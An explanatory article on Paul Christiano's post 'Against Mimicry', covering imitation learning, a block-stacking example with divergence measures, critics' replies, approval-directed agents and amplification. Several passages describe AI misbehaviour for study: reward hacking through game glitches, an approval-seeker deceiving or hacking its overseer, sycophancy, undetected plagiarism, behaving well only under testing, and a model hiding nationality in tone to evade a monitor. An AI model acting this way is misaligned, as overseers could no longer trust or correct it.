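# Paul Christiano's "Against Mimicry" and the limits of imitating humans

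## The case for an AI that copies its user

*Against mimicry* is a short blog post by Paul Christiano, an American researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. It discusses a simple design for a safe AI, a machine that predicts what its user would do in its situation and then does that. Christiano calls this machine a "copycat" and the strategy mimicry. He finds the idea more sensible than it first appears and likes the argument for its safety, but concludes that it has a serious flaw. Machines and people have different abilities, so a machine usually cannot match a person exactly, and it is then unclear which of its possible behaviours counts as the best imitation. Christiano does not claim that this makes copying people dangerous, only that there is no longer a guarantee that the machine will never do anything its user would not, which is what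 made copying look safe.

### The post and its date

Christiano wrote the post while he was a doctoral student in theoretical computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. It belongs to a series of about forty posts on Medium, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, which he described as speculations on the design of safe and efficient AI. He then used "AI control" to mean what is now called alignment, though researchers today mostly use the phrase for measures that keep an untrusted AI from doing damage. He later renamed the blog AI Alignment. Copies of the posts also appeared on Arbital, a site for explanations of mathematics and AI safety.

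The money came from the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, which awarded $6.5 million to 37 researchers in its first round. Christiano received $50,000, according to the institute's public grant record, *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023). In his project summary, he looked for a middle way between two unattractive options. A person can approve every decision an AI makes, which is safe but becomes slow and expensive as the AI grows more capable. Or the AI can pursue a goal by itself, which is cheap but dangerous if the goal is wrong. Christiano proposed to study systems whose behaviour depends on what a human operator would have done if asked, and the copycat is the most literal version of that idea.

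He later led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, appointed him to its board.

People usually date *Against mimicry* to 2016, probably because the Arbital copies of the blog's posts date from February of that year, but it is likely older. Its sequel, *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, opens with Christiano saying he has "talked recently" about two ways for an AI to make decisions, including imitation. The sequel offers some of the benefits of imitation without "the same fundamental obstruction", which fits the problem he describes in *Against mimicry*. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, dates the sequel to 19 September 2015 in its bibliography, so *Against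 mimicry* had probably appeared by then. This is an inference from the content of the two posts, and the order of posts on the blog's index cannot confirm it, because the index lists a December 2015 post well ahead of the September sequel.

### Learning by imitation and learning by reward

Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce a demonstrator's behaviour. The developer first collects examples (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is a situation and each y is what the demonstrator did in it. In the version that Taylor and colleagues discuss, x is a question and y is one particular person's answer. The learner has a large set of adjustable numbers, written θ, which determine the probability p(y | x) that it assigns to each possible action in each situation. One standard way to train it is to adjust θ so as to make this sum as large as possible:

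log p(y₁ | x₁) + log p(y₂ | x₂) + … + log p(yₙ | xₙ)

The sum goes up when the learner gives more probability to the demonstrator's actual actions. It doesn't measure whether those actions were a good idea. In a new situation, the learner works out what the demonstrator would probably do and does it.

Reinforcement learning trains a system using a reward, a number that rates how well it is doing. The system tries out actions, and training makes it more likely to repeat the ones that led to a higher total. Nobody needs to show it what to do, and it can discover strategies that no human has thought of. That freedom is also the main worry about reinforcement learning. Taylor and colleagues describe a system that learns to play a video game with the score as its reward. If the game has a glitch that yields a huge score, a capable enough learner will find it and ignore the parts of the game its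 programmers cared about. They point out that making such a system smarter can make it worse at playing the game as intended, because it finds more loopholes. A system trained to copy human players has no such incentive and would use the glitch about as often as they did.

Christiano argued in *How common is imitation?* (2016) that imitation was already a dominant way of training machines, even though few researchers describe their work as imitation learning. On his view, a system that recognizes objects in photographs copies the people who labelled the training photographs. Translation software copies human translators, and speech transcription copies human transcribers. He treated reinforcement learning and game-playing programs as the exceptions. Even there he saw interest in imitation, because outside simple domains it is hard to write down a reward that produces the desired behaviour.

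Christiano also predicted in that post that as AI systems grew more capable, these techniques "may simply stop working and so be replaced or augmented". He did not expect them to become dangerous. Developers have since augmented imitation more than they have replaced it. They first train today's language models to imitate on an enormous scale, by completing text that people wrote, and then add reinforcement learning. One form of reinforcement learning uses human ratings as the reward, and Christiano did some of the foundational work on it. Whether imitation is as harmless as he expected is more disputed, and the answer depends on whom the machine is copying.

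### Three objections that Christiano answers

Christiano first addresses three objections to the copycat that he thinks are weaker than they look, then turns to the flaw he considers serious.

It is unclear what a person would do "in the AI's situation", because a person has no wheels or gripper and does not receive the machine's sensor readings. Christiano therefore imagines the user operating the AI by remote control. The user still acts in their own interest, but their outputs have exactly the same format as the AI's, such as motor commands for a robot. A developer can then record these outputs and use them as training data.

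The user may still know things that the AI does not. Christiano says the prediction problem accounts for this difference, because the AI predicts the user's behaviour as well as it can from its sensor readings. That is enough to define the task, but the AI can still act worse than the user. Suppose a user steers a delivery robot past a blind corner and stops whenever they hear a car coming, which happens on one trip in ten. If the robot has a camera but no microphone, and the camera shows nothing useful, the best prediction is a 10% chance of stopping on any given trip. A copycat that acts on this prediction will stop as often as the user, but at random, so when a car is coming it will drive on nine times out of ten.

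Another worry is that the user may be bad at the task. In 2015, robotic control systems could already do things that a person operating the robot by hand would find very difficult, and Christiano expected the gap to widen. He suggests that the AI should imitate a human who has help from another AI. For example, one system might handle basic motions. The user instructs it to carry out a longer job, and a second system is trained on the record of those instructions to combine the motions. Christiano calls repeating this step with better and better assistants "bootstrapping", and the idea later grew into his proposal for amplification.

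This answer matters because many people assume that an imitator can never be better than a human. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, another post in the series, Christiano writes that AI safety researchers had historically ignored imitation for this reason. He thinks the assumption is not quite right, since demonstrators who use AI systems can perform far beyond unaided human ability. He called it "a big open question" whether such a scheme could use everything an AI is able to do. A system that copies a user and an assistant together will also do what the pair would do, rather than what the user would do alone, so if the assistant has a dangerous fault, the copy can learn it too.

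The last of the three objections is that prediction is a roundabout way to get anything done. Someone who wants a bridge could build a machthat designs bridges rather than one that predicts what an engineer would do. Christiano replies that a predictor can use ordinary problem-solving methods as tools. For example, it can run a planning algorithm to predict which plan a person will follow, because people tend to choose plans that work. A chess engine would similarly help to predict a grandmaster's moves.

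Christiano's worked example is Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng's 2004 method. Their program searches for a scoring rule that separates the human expert's behaviour from everything the learner has tried so far. Reinforcement learning then finds a new strategy that scores well under that rule, and the two steps repeat until no rule of the permitted kind can distinguish the learner from the expert. Although the method relies heavily on reinforcement learning, its target is still imitation. Christiano notes that the learner will not outperform the expert and will reproduce every quirk that the scoring rules can measure.

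This reply shows that imitation does not rule out efficient methods, but not that imitation is easy. Christiano concedes in the same post that learning to copy someone is often harder than reaching the goal some other way. Taylor and colleagues similarly thought that a system might need a detailed psychological model of an engineer to imitate that engineer inventing a new kind of jet engine, and that building the model could be much harder than teaching the system engineering. Christiano was less worried about the difficulty, because researchers were already working on it and he saw no reason for it to become radically worse as AI improved.

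### What the copycat rules out

The copycat is appealing because it "never does anything you wouldn't do". Christiano writes that this "cleanly rules out most of the possible catastrophic outcomes" in a way that is unusually simple and easy to understand. In his example, the copycat will not devise an elaborate scheme to take over the world unless its user would do so in its place.

Copying the user rules out disasters in which an AI chooses a course of action that its user would have rejected. Taylor and colleagues describe a system that plans a search for a cure for Parkinson's disease. The researchers would be happy with a plan to rent computers and search through possible remedies, but not with one to fill the world with robotic laboratories that run experiments quickly and wreck the biosphere. A system designed only to find the cure may choose the laboratories, so its designers have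 to foresee that plan and forbid it. An accurate copy of one of the researchers would rent the computers without anyone having to write down what is wrong with the other plan, because it would also copy the researcher's judgment.

The argument does not cover harm that the user would also have caused. An AI that copies a careless user will be careless, and one that copies a well-meaning user who misunderstands a chemical plant will misunderstand it in the same way. The argument therefore requires a user who would behave well with the AI's powers. Taylor and colleagues build this requirement into their target, which is what a *trusted* human would have done after some time to think. They argue that if a system optimizes this target correctly, the outcome is no worse than if the trusted human had the AI's capabilities.

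This assumption is harder to make for language models, because they learn from everyone whose writing ended up in the training data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that such imitation can itself be dangerous. Humans have goals, and many kinds of people in the AI's position might deceive others or disobey instructions to protect themselves or gain freedom. An AI may also be able to act much faster and on a far larger scale than the people it learned from. Developers try to make the model imitate benevolent characters, but they cannot foresee every context in which it might imitate a different kind. This is a good objection to the view that a language model is safe because it learned from people. It is weaker against Christiano's copycat, which imitates one known user, although even a decent user has probably never shown how they would behave with the powers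 of an advanced AI.

The safety case also depends on accurate predictions. In his summary for the Future of Life Institute, Christiano acknowledged that a safe system must not cause harm "by incorrectly predicting the human operator". If a copycat makes 10,000 decisions and departs from what its user would do in just one out of every thousand, it will do about ten things the user wouldn't have done. Most of them may be trivial, but the copycat was supposed to do none.

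Accuracy can even become a hazard if a designer has the AI pursue it by any available means. Taylor and colleagues warn that such a system might perform brain surgery on the trusted human to find out what they would really have done. Surgery wouldn't help a learner that only fits a fixed set of recorded examples, so the simple safety argument applies better to that learner than to an agent that acts in the world to improve its predictions.

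Cohen and Hutter (2025) still defend the safety case. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, they examine six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate humans could drive humanity extinct, and argue that these arguments fail. One of the six is an argument Christiano made in 2016, but it is separate from his complaint in *Against mimicry*, which concerns a kind of inaccuracy that more data will not fix. For instance, a robot whose arm is slower than its user's hand will still be slower after a million demonstrations. Christiano's example of a robot that stacks blocks shows how badly a faithful attempt to copy the user can turn out in such cases.

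## Why the best imitation can be to fail

*Against mimicry* holds that most realistic systems will be unable to copy a human exactly in any rich domain. Even a machine that beats people at most tasks may be unable to match them at others, and an exact copy has to match the human at all of them.

In Christiano's example, a human is training a robot to stack blocks. The human succeeds in 95% of trials and takes about 3 seconds. In the other 5%, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can stack the blocks too, but only slowly, taking 10 seconds. It can also fail almost exactly as the human does.

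Anyone who wanted the blocks stacked would want this robot to take 10 seconds to stack them. But the human never stacks the blocks slowly, and the robot can't stack them quickly, so the only behavior they share is dropping the blocks. Christiano concludes that for many natural definitions of "best", the best way for the robot to imitate the human is to fail every time.

### Measuring the match

Each trial ends in a fast success, a slow success or a failure. The human succeeds quickly with probability 0.95 and fails with probability 0.05. The robot never succeeds quickly. It fails with probability q and otherwise succeeds slowly. The table compares a robot that fails as often as the human (q = 0.05) with one that always fails (q = 1). Higher numbers mean a better match in the top row, and lower numbers mean a better match in the other rows.

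| Measure | Slow success in 95% of trials | Failure in every trial |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that human and robot do the same thing | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| KL(robot, human) | infinite | 3.0 |
| KL(human, robot), with a small chance of fast success added | 6.51 | 6.36 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.658 | 0.593 |
| Total variation | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The top row gives the chance that the human and the robot do the same thing in two independent trials. They can match only if both fail, which has probability 0.05 × q. A robot that always fails matches the human one time in 20, while one with the human's failure rate matches one time in 400.

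The Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution, P, is from another, Q:

KL(P, Q) = sum over all outcomes x of P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

KL(P, Q) is zero when the two distributions are identical and infinite when P allows something that Q rules out. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. The order of the distributions matters. KL(robot, human) reflects how surprising the robot's behaviour would be to an observer who expected the human's. Even an occasional slow success makes it infinite, because the human never produces one. Only the robot that always fails has a finite divergence, ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0 nats.

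Most imitation learning uses the opposite order. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, show that behavioural cloning, the standard training method that maximizes the probability of the demonstrator's recorded actions, minimizes KL(human, robot). In the example this is infinite whatever the robot does, because the human often succeeds quickly and the robot never can. To get a usable answer, suppose the robot has a fixed chance of one in a thousand of a fast success. The divergence is then

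0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.001) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 / q)

The left-hand term doesn't depend on q, and the right-hand term falls as q rises, so training pushes q to its maximum, now 0.999. Slow success doesn't appear in the formula because the human never succeeds slowly, so any probability the robot gives it is wasted.

The small difference in the table adds up over many demonstrations. If the human stacks the blocks 100 times and fails five times, that record is about 3.2 million times (20 to the fifth power) more probable under the robot that fails whenever it can than under the robot that usually succeeds slowly. However, doubling the robot's chance of a fast success, from 0.001 to 0.002, would reduce the divergence by 0.66 nats, more than four times the reduction it can get by failing more often. So a learner that can still get closer to the human's real technique gains more by doing that, and puts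 only the remaining probability on failure.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence treats the two distributions alike. It is the average of the KL divergences from each of them to an equal mixture of both, so it cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.693. Generative adversarial imitation learning trains a second system, the discriminator, to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's, and rewards the learner when the discriminator misclassifies its behaviour as the expert's. According to *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020), this method minimizes the Jensen-Shannon divergence if the discriminator is the best possible one.

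The robot is harder to tell from the human when it fails than when it succeeds slowly, however often it fails. Say half the trials come from the human, who fails 5% of the time, and half from the robot, which fails with probability q. A slow success always identifies the robot, but a failure came from the robot with probability q / (q + 0.05). This is 50% when the robot fails as often as the human, and only 95% even when the robot always fails.

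Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It equals the most by which a detector's rate of labeling a single trial "robot" can be higher for the robot than for the human. Here it is 0.95 for every q from 0.05 to 1, so always failing is only tied for best. At any of these values, the best detector is right 97.5% of the time if it sees the robot and the human equally often. Christiano writes that failing every time makes the robot as hard as possible to distinguish from the human. That is correct if the detector's score depends on its confidence, but if it only has to name the right one, slow success at the human's rate is just as hard to detect.

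A more reliable human would not solve the problem. If the human dropped the blocks only once in a thousand trials, always failing would still give the robot its best chance of matching the human, and it would still be the only way to keep KL(robot, human) finite. If the human never failed, the robot's behavior would never match the human's, and each of these measures would give the same result for every q, so the demonstrations would provide no reason to prefer stacking the blocks to dropping them.

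A different measure can help in one task and hurt in another. Ke and colleagues describe a demonstrator who avoids a tree by steering left half the time and right half the time. Their learner cannot match this exactly because its steering angles can only cluster around a single value. If it minimizes KL(human, learner), it spreads its steering across both sides and often drives into the tree between them. If it minimizes KL(learner, human), it picks one side. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) calls the first behaviour "mode-covering" and the second "mode-seeking". Ke and colleagues recommend the mode-seeking version, which is sensible for the tree, but for the blocks it gives an infinite penalty to even a single slow success.

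### Why the guarantee fails

KL(robot, human) puts an infinite penalty on anything the human never does, so it is close to a mathematical version of the copycat's promise never to do anything its user wouldn't do. The block-stacking robot can keep that promise only by dropping the blocks every time, and even then only if each trial is considered separately. A human who fails once in 20 trials will fail all ten trials in a run only about once in ten trillion runs, but this robot will fail all ten every time.

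The robot's user would much rather it stacked the blocks slowly, even though this breaks the guarantee that it will only do things the user might do. Christiano therefore says that the guarantee is unwanted as well as missing. In a richer task, it may be impossible to keep. If the robot's failures also differ slightly from the user's, then nothing it does is exactly what the user might do.

Close but imperfect imitation would still give a useful, if weaker, guarantee. If the total variation distance between a robot and its user were 0.001, no event could be more than 0.1 percentage points more likely with the robot in charge. But the block-stacking robot cannot get below 0.95, and a bound that loose permits almost anything. Christiano makes the same point when he describes a target that the system cannot "even meet any quantitative approximation to". What the robot does then depends on how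 its training handles a target it cannot reach, which the instruction to copy the human does not specify.

### Choosing what counts as similar

One response is to ignore time, so that a fast success and a slow one count as the same outcome. A robot that succeeds slowly in 95% of trials then has a divergence of zero on every measure above. But someone has to decide that time doesn't matter for the task. It probably doesn't for a pile of blocks, but it does for a driver who has to brake.

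Arbital's *Selective similarity metrics for imitation*, which jessicat last edited in March 2016, proposes making such decisions part of training. The developer scores the imitator more heavily on the aspects of behaviour that matter. One version matches only certain averages. If a person answers a question with a number, for instance, the system might learn only the mean and spread of their answers. Developers can also combine scoring rules in a weighted sum.

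The result depends on which average the developer matches. Suppose a failed attempt at stacking takes 2 seconds. The human's average time per trial is then 2.95 seconds, and a robot that fails in about 88% of trials and succeeds slowly in the rest has the same average. A developer who matched only average time would get a robot that usually drops the blocks, while matching the average success rate would give the robot they wanted.

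The developer could instead use a measure that accounts for how different the outcomes are, such as the Wasserstein distance. It treats each distribution as a pile of earth and finds the least work needed to reshape one into the other. If the developer puts a slow success at a distance of 1 from a fast one, and a collapse at a distance of 10, then the robot that succeeds slowly in 95% of trials is 0.95 away from the human and the robot that always fails is 9.5 away. The best robot then fails as often as the human does. If the developer swaps the two distances, the best robot always fails. The distance can be computed either way, but it favors the slow, successful robot only if the developer has already decided that being slow is a smaller departure from the human than dropping the blocks.

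Measuring how close an imitation is to the original is easy with blocks and much harder with tasks like writing answers to questions. A reader may see that a clumsy correct answer is closer to an expert's answer than a fluent wrong one, but a formula that compares the words may well rank them the other way round.

Robotics researchers encountered this problem long before Christiano's post. In 2000, Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn used a simulated chess world to study how the measure used to judge imitation changes the imitator's behavior when it and the demonstrator have different bodies. They distinguished between copying a demonstrator's actions and copying the effects of those actions. In a simple example from *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, a human can move only by walking and an AI only by crawling. Both can cross a room, but if the AI has to copy the human's movements, it can't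 move at all.

Copying effects would fix the block-stacking robot, but it would lose some of the copycat's appeal, which was that developers wouldn't have to list everything that matters. A robot that copies a person's movements also copies the care they take, such as keeping the arm away from a bystander. If it copies only the finished stack, it won't learn any of this care unless the developer thinks to include it. According to Arbital, the safety of selective metrics is unclear, because an AI that departs from the human way of doing a task may be acting dangerously. To allow only the harmless departures, the developer has to know beforehand which ones they are.

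Robotics researchers now make these choices routinely. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies robots that learn from one video whose timing differs from their own. Methods that compare the robot with the video frame by frame worked badly. Huey and colleagues instead rewarded the robot for reaching the same subgoals in the same order, however long it took. The average score rose from 0.11 with the best frame-by-frame method to 0.50 on a set of simulated robot tasks, and from 6.55 to 43.3 on simulated humanoid tasks. Slow stacking would do well under this rule. The improvement came from the researchers' judgment that order matters and speed doesn't, which the robot could not have learned from the video alone.

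Other researchers try to identify what the robot cannot copy. Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026), in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, note that human demonstrations can include motions too quick for a robot, and that learning from these motions can make the robot fail or become unstable. Their system estimates which motions are feasible for the robot and gives the others less weight in training. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) applies a similar approach to transitions, the small steps from one state to the next.

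These methods judge motions or steps rather than whole attempts. This matters because a developer who discarded every block-stacking trial that the robot couldn't reproduce would throw away all the successes and train the robot on the failures.

### Michael Cohen's reply

Michael Cohen, who later defended the safety of imitation with Marcus Hutter, replied to Christiano's argument in an online discussion in 2019. He didn't see why a good approximation of ideal prediction would fail to do what we want. He granted that an imitator with too little data or a poor method of prediction could go wrong in the way the example describes. But he expected an imitator to learn whatever human abilities it "can" learn. He called the complaint that we would really like the robot to solve the task "just a wish for safe AGI" (artificial general intelligence). He agreed that a more capable design than imitation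 would be better if someone could make it safe.

Cohen's answer works well when the learner lacks data. A robot that has seen only three trials may have a poor idea of what its user does, and more trials will correct it. The answer helps much less when the robot can't do what the human does. The block-stacking robot can copy only the human's failures, so if it learns everything it can from the human, it will learn to fail. More demonstrations will only make it more certain that the human never stacks the blocks slowly.

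Cohen's own formal work has the same gap. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed an imitator that uses several plausible models of its demonstrator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and with the remaining probability it defers to the demonstrator. As it learns, the models' predictions differ less, so it defers less often. Cohen and colleagues proved that events which are very unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator. But the proof assumes that one of the imitator's models is exactly right, a condition called realizability, which they concede is infeasible in many contexts.

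Asking for help wouldn't solve the block-stacking robot's problem either, because the robot isn't uncertain about what its user would do. It can confidently predict that the user would stack the blocks in 3 seconds and still be unable to stack them that fast. Cohen and colleagues also bound the KL divergence in the order KL(imitator, demonstrator). They see this as an advantage because it allows for actions that only the demonstrator would take, but not for actions that only the imitator would take. That rules out slow stacking, which only the robot would do.

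One objection to this example is that Christiano's user operates the robot by remote control, so an arm that is slow for the robot should be slow for the user too. The user would then demonstrate slow stacking, which the robot could copy. This largely resolves the problem of the slow arm, but the learner may have other limits that the user doesn't share. Its network may be too small, or its training may get stuck before it reaches the right behaviour. Suppose a small language model is copying an expert programmer who usually writes a short, clever solution and occasionally writes "I don't know". The model might be able to solve the same problems by slow trial and error, but the expert never works that way, so the model may imitate the expert better by typing "I don't know", which both can do equally well.

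Christiano later explained that he mostly had in mind an AI that imitates a human helped by other AIs. Such a team can keep improving, so the AI that copies it may never catch up. Cohen's reply is weakest for this kind of AI, and so is Cohen and Hutter's 2025 argument for the safety of imitation, which relies on the expectation that an advanced imitation learner "will likely imitate humans well".

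Cohen's other point, about wishing for safe AGI, is more persuasive. The copycat was supposed to be safe, and a robot that keeps dropping blocks is useless but harmless. If that were the worst result, the argument would show only that imitation can be a poor way to get work done. But an autopilot that copied only its pilot's rare bad landings would be extremely dangerous, even though the pilot had made every one of those landings. For a task like that, getting the job done is part of being safe, and the developer needs some way to tell the machine that a clumsy landing is better than a crash.

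## Approval, easier demonstrations and amplification

At the end of *Against mimicry*, Christiano says the most obvious response to the problem is maximization. The machine would choose whatever scores highest on some measure, even if the aim is still to reproduce what a person does. He thought it was the only response anyone understood well at the time, but he hoped to avoid some of its risks, so he looked for ways to repair imitation.

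### Scoring outcomes or actions

A developer can use inverse reinforcement learning to apply maximization to outcomes. The machine infers from demonstrations what reward the human seems to be pursuing, then pursues it in its own way. If it inferred that the human wanted a finished pile of blocks, it would stack them slowly. According to Taylor and colleagues, this method had already been used to fly autonomous helicopters at human level, but they doubted that it would scale safely because it assumes that people act to maximize a reward, when they are often irrational or ill-informed. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, add that nobody observes a person's true preferences, so the data cannot determine which model of those preferences is right. For example, a human who drops the blocks in 5% of trials may be clumsy, or may sometimes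 want them dropped.

The developer can instead apply maximization to actions. A person rates how well each action reproduces the intended behavior, and the machine takes the one it expects to score best. Slow stacking would again do well. Christiano had proposed a design of this kind before *Against mimicry*, in *Approval directed agents* (2014). There, an AI called Arthur estimates how highly its human overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating.

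Hugh rarely has to rate anything, because Arthur mostly acts on predictions of Hugh's ratings. One overseer can therefore direct many agents, and Arthur can make a decision in a second by predicting what Hugh would say after hours of thought. But Arthur only does things that look good to both of them, so the weaker of the two limits how good the decisions are. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even when better ones exist. Christiano suggests that Hugh could rate smaller steps, such as which line of play to explore next, and that many well-judged small steps could add up to a system much smarter than Hugh.

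Hugh should penalize excessive caution much less than a fatal mistake. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur has to decide whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and turning back only 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead rated turning back 0.995 whether or not the bridge would collapse, Arthur would turn back.

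Christiano's main argument for approval over goals is that mistakes do less damage. If Hugh is bored and rates actions superficially, Arthur will do sloppy work, but he won't have acquired a wrong goal to protect from correction.

### The risk of seeking the highest rating

In *In defense of maximization*, Christiano considers what might happen if an AI always looks for the action its overseer would approve of most. People want good consequences, and approval is only a proxy for them. Actions that people approve of usually have good consequences, but the highest-rated ones may not. The overseer might misunderstand the highest-rated action, or it might come with an argument designed to exploit human weaknesses. In an extreme case, just viewing the proposal could compromise the overseer's computer and give the AI control of the ratings.

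Christiano offers four safeguards:

- The overseer rates actions, not consequences. The AI then has no reason to search through all possible futures for one that scores well by accident, although it could still try to mislead or attack the overseer.
- While rating an action, the overseer can get help from other AI systems that are about as capable as the one under review. For example, two systems could argue for different actions while the overseer moderates.
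- Before rating anything, the overseer can use slightly weaker AI systems to find flaws in the rating process. This is important for attacks that would do irreversible damage as soon as they succeeded.
- The AI's internal steps can also be approval-directed. If it takes each step of its reasoning only because the overseer would approve, it should never start looking for ways to deceive the overseer.

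Christiano thought these safeguards were plausibly sufficient, and said he had no credible concrete scenario in which maximizing approval would be especially problematic. A mild version of the problem now occurs in practice. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models trained on human ratings can become sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear. Taylor and colleagues had already described a case in which even a smarter overseer might fail. A system that writes novels could plagiarize one and reword it, which is easy to do and hard to detect. They discussed Christiano's suggestion that the system also produce a report to help the overseer, such as a list of the books it drew on, but did not know what kind of report would expose every sort of misconduct.

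The last safeguard is the most doubtful. Christiano thought the biggest question was whether an AI's internal reasoning could work by approval. In *Approval directed agents*, he had conceded that developers would have little control over an agent's internal workings if they found the agent by testing many candidates as black boxes. Such an agent might maximize approval in tests and do something else later. He thought developers were unlikely to build AI this way, but training a large neural network from end to end is closer to this kind of search than to assembling an agent from parts that an overseer has approved.

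The evidence for rating actions instead of consequences is better. Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, describe their method as a way to formalize and test a target similar to Christiano's. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent chooses an action to maximize its immediate reward plus the rewards it expects later. With MONA, the agent ignores later rewards and maximizes

immediate reward + the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later

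The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing how the action turned out.

In one experiment, a language model rewrote invented loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve each one using only the rewritten text. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to pass on the nationality through its tone, for instance by describing the same finances more favorably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. With MONA, the model didn't do this, and it scored about as well as it could have without knowing the nationality.

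The cheating came back when the researchers based approval on outcomes, by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task and scoring the result. This supports Christiano's view that the overseer should judge the action itself. But MONA only removes the incentive for tricks that take several steps. The agent can still gain by fooling the overseer about a single action, which is the danger Christiano's first safeguard leaves open. MONA may also miss good strategies that no human would recognize in advance. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it could have found move 37, a famous AlphaGo move that Go experts at first took for a blunder.

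### Meeting halfway

Christiano's other way out keeps imitation but changes what the human demonstrates. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, the human does the task in a way that the machine can copy. Hugh and Arthur play a game with a second AI, Eva, who judges which of them produced each piece of work. In each round:

1. Hugh does the task. He must succeed, but he tries to make his work look like Arthur's.
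2. Arthur tries to make his work look like Hugh's. Nobody tells him what the task is for.
3. Eva guesses who produced which piece of work, and all three adjust before the next round.

In the block-stacking example, Eva would first recognize Hugh by his speed, so he would slow down and take 10 seconds. Arthur would then look like Hugh if he stacked the blocks slowly, but Eva could identify him if he dropped them. Training Arthur to imitate Hugh would therefore reward him for stacking the blocks, not for dropping them as before.

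This works only if Eva can learn to tell success from failure. If she can, she will be able to tell Arthur from Hugh when Arthur keeps failing and Hugh keeps succeeding. Arthur therefore ends up doing the task, as long as he and Hugh can do it in some way that looks the same to Eva. If the task is answering questions and Eva can't distinguish a correct answer from a fluent wrong one, Arthur can win by writing fluent nonsense.

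Christiano calls what Arthur can learn in this way the "intersection" of his abilities and Hugh's. It contains a task if both can do it in ways that Eva can't tell apart. More precisely, a task is outside the intersection if Eva can learn to sort the ways of doing it into two groups, H and A, where Hugh cannot learn any method in A and Arthur cannot learn any in H. For the human who can only walk and the AI that can only crawl, H contains walking and A contains crawling, so crossing a room is outside the intersection. If Hugh could also crawl, he would crawl and Arthur would copy him.

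*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* compares this game with Abbeel and Ng's 2004 method, where a program plays Eva's part. Their method assumes that the learner can do as well as the expert under any of the program's scoring rules. Christiano uses a video game to show what can happen when this assumption fails. A human player sometimes collects a star, which the AI can't learn to do. Eva may adopt the rule that anyone who collects a star is human. The AI will then spend its time chasing stars and may finish with very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score by playing differently.

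Christiano proposes that Hugh look at Eva's rule and stop collecting stars. Eva then has to look for another difference, and they repeat the process until she can't find one or Hugh can't remove the one she finds. A rule about stars is easy to understand, but a rule about how a player moves through the game might not be. Hugh therefore needs Eva to explain her judgments, or enough feedback to learn them by trial and error. He could also use an AI assistant that accepts instructions such as "move to point X" to make his movements look less human.

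Playing the full game for every decision would take too much work, so Christiano proposes that Arthur usually just act. Occasionally, the system would pause before carrying out Arthur's choice, and Hugh would choose an action without seeing Arthur's. Eva would then guess which action was whose. Because Arthur doesn't know when this will happen, he should always choose the action most likely to pass as Hugh's.

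In a 2019 discussion of *Against mimicry*, Michael Cohen replied that he thought meeting halfway was more like getting the worst of both worlds, or at least no better than imitation. He has a point about ability, because Arthur can't use any skill that Hugh lacks and so may do worse than an approval-directed agent. Hugh can give crawling a high rating if he sees that it gets Arthur across the room, even if Hugh can't crawl himself.

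Meeting halfway can do better than plain imitation in the case that worried Christiano, because it gets the blocks stacked. Hugh gives up speed during the demonstrations, but Arthur could never have used that speed. The scheme also keeps some of the safety of imitation, since Hugh chooses how to do the task and nobody trains Arthur to bring about a result in the world. Christiano claimed only that it would partly combine the benefits of imitation and approval. Its weakness is that Hugh has to work hard to find a method that a very different mind can copy.

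### From bootstrapping to amplification

Neither approach gets far beyond human ability by itself. Approval is limited by what Hugh can judge, and meeting halfway is limited by what he can do. Christiano therefore wanted to make Hugh more capable by giving him AI assistants, as he had suggested in *Against mimicry*. *Approval directed agents* applies this to oversight, with Arthur advising Hugh or overseeing his own more powerful successor. Christiano was less sure that this bootstrapping would work with meeting halfway, where the assisted human has to remain easy to copy.

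In 2016 he developed bootstrapping into an explicit training scheme called ALBA. A human trains an AI, copies of that AI help the human train a more capable one, and the process repeats. This became iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested in a 2018 paper. They write H for the human, X for the AI and Amplify^H(X) for the human working with several copies of X. The human breaks a question into smaller ones, the copies answer these, and the human combines the answers. X then learns to give the combined answer directly, a step often called distillation. As X improves, the human and the copies produce better answers for X to learn from.

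At first X answers at random, so the human can only answer easy questions. X learns those answers, which lets the human answer slightly harder questions with its help, and so on. The human and X together need to be only a little better than X alone for X to keep improving.

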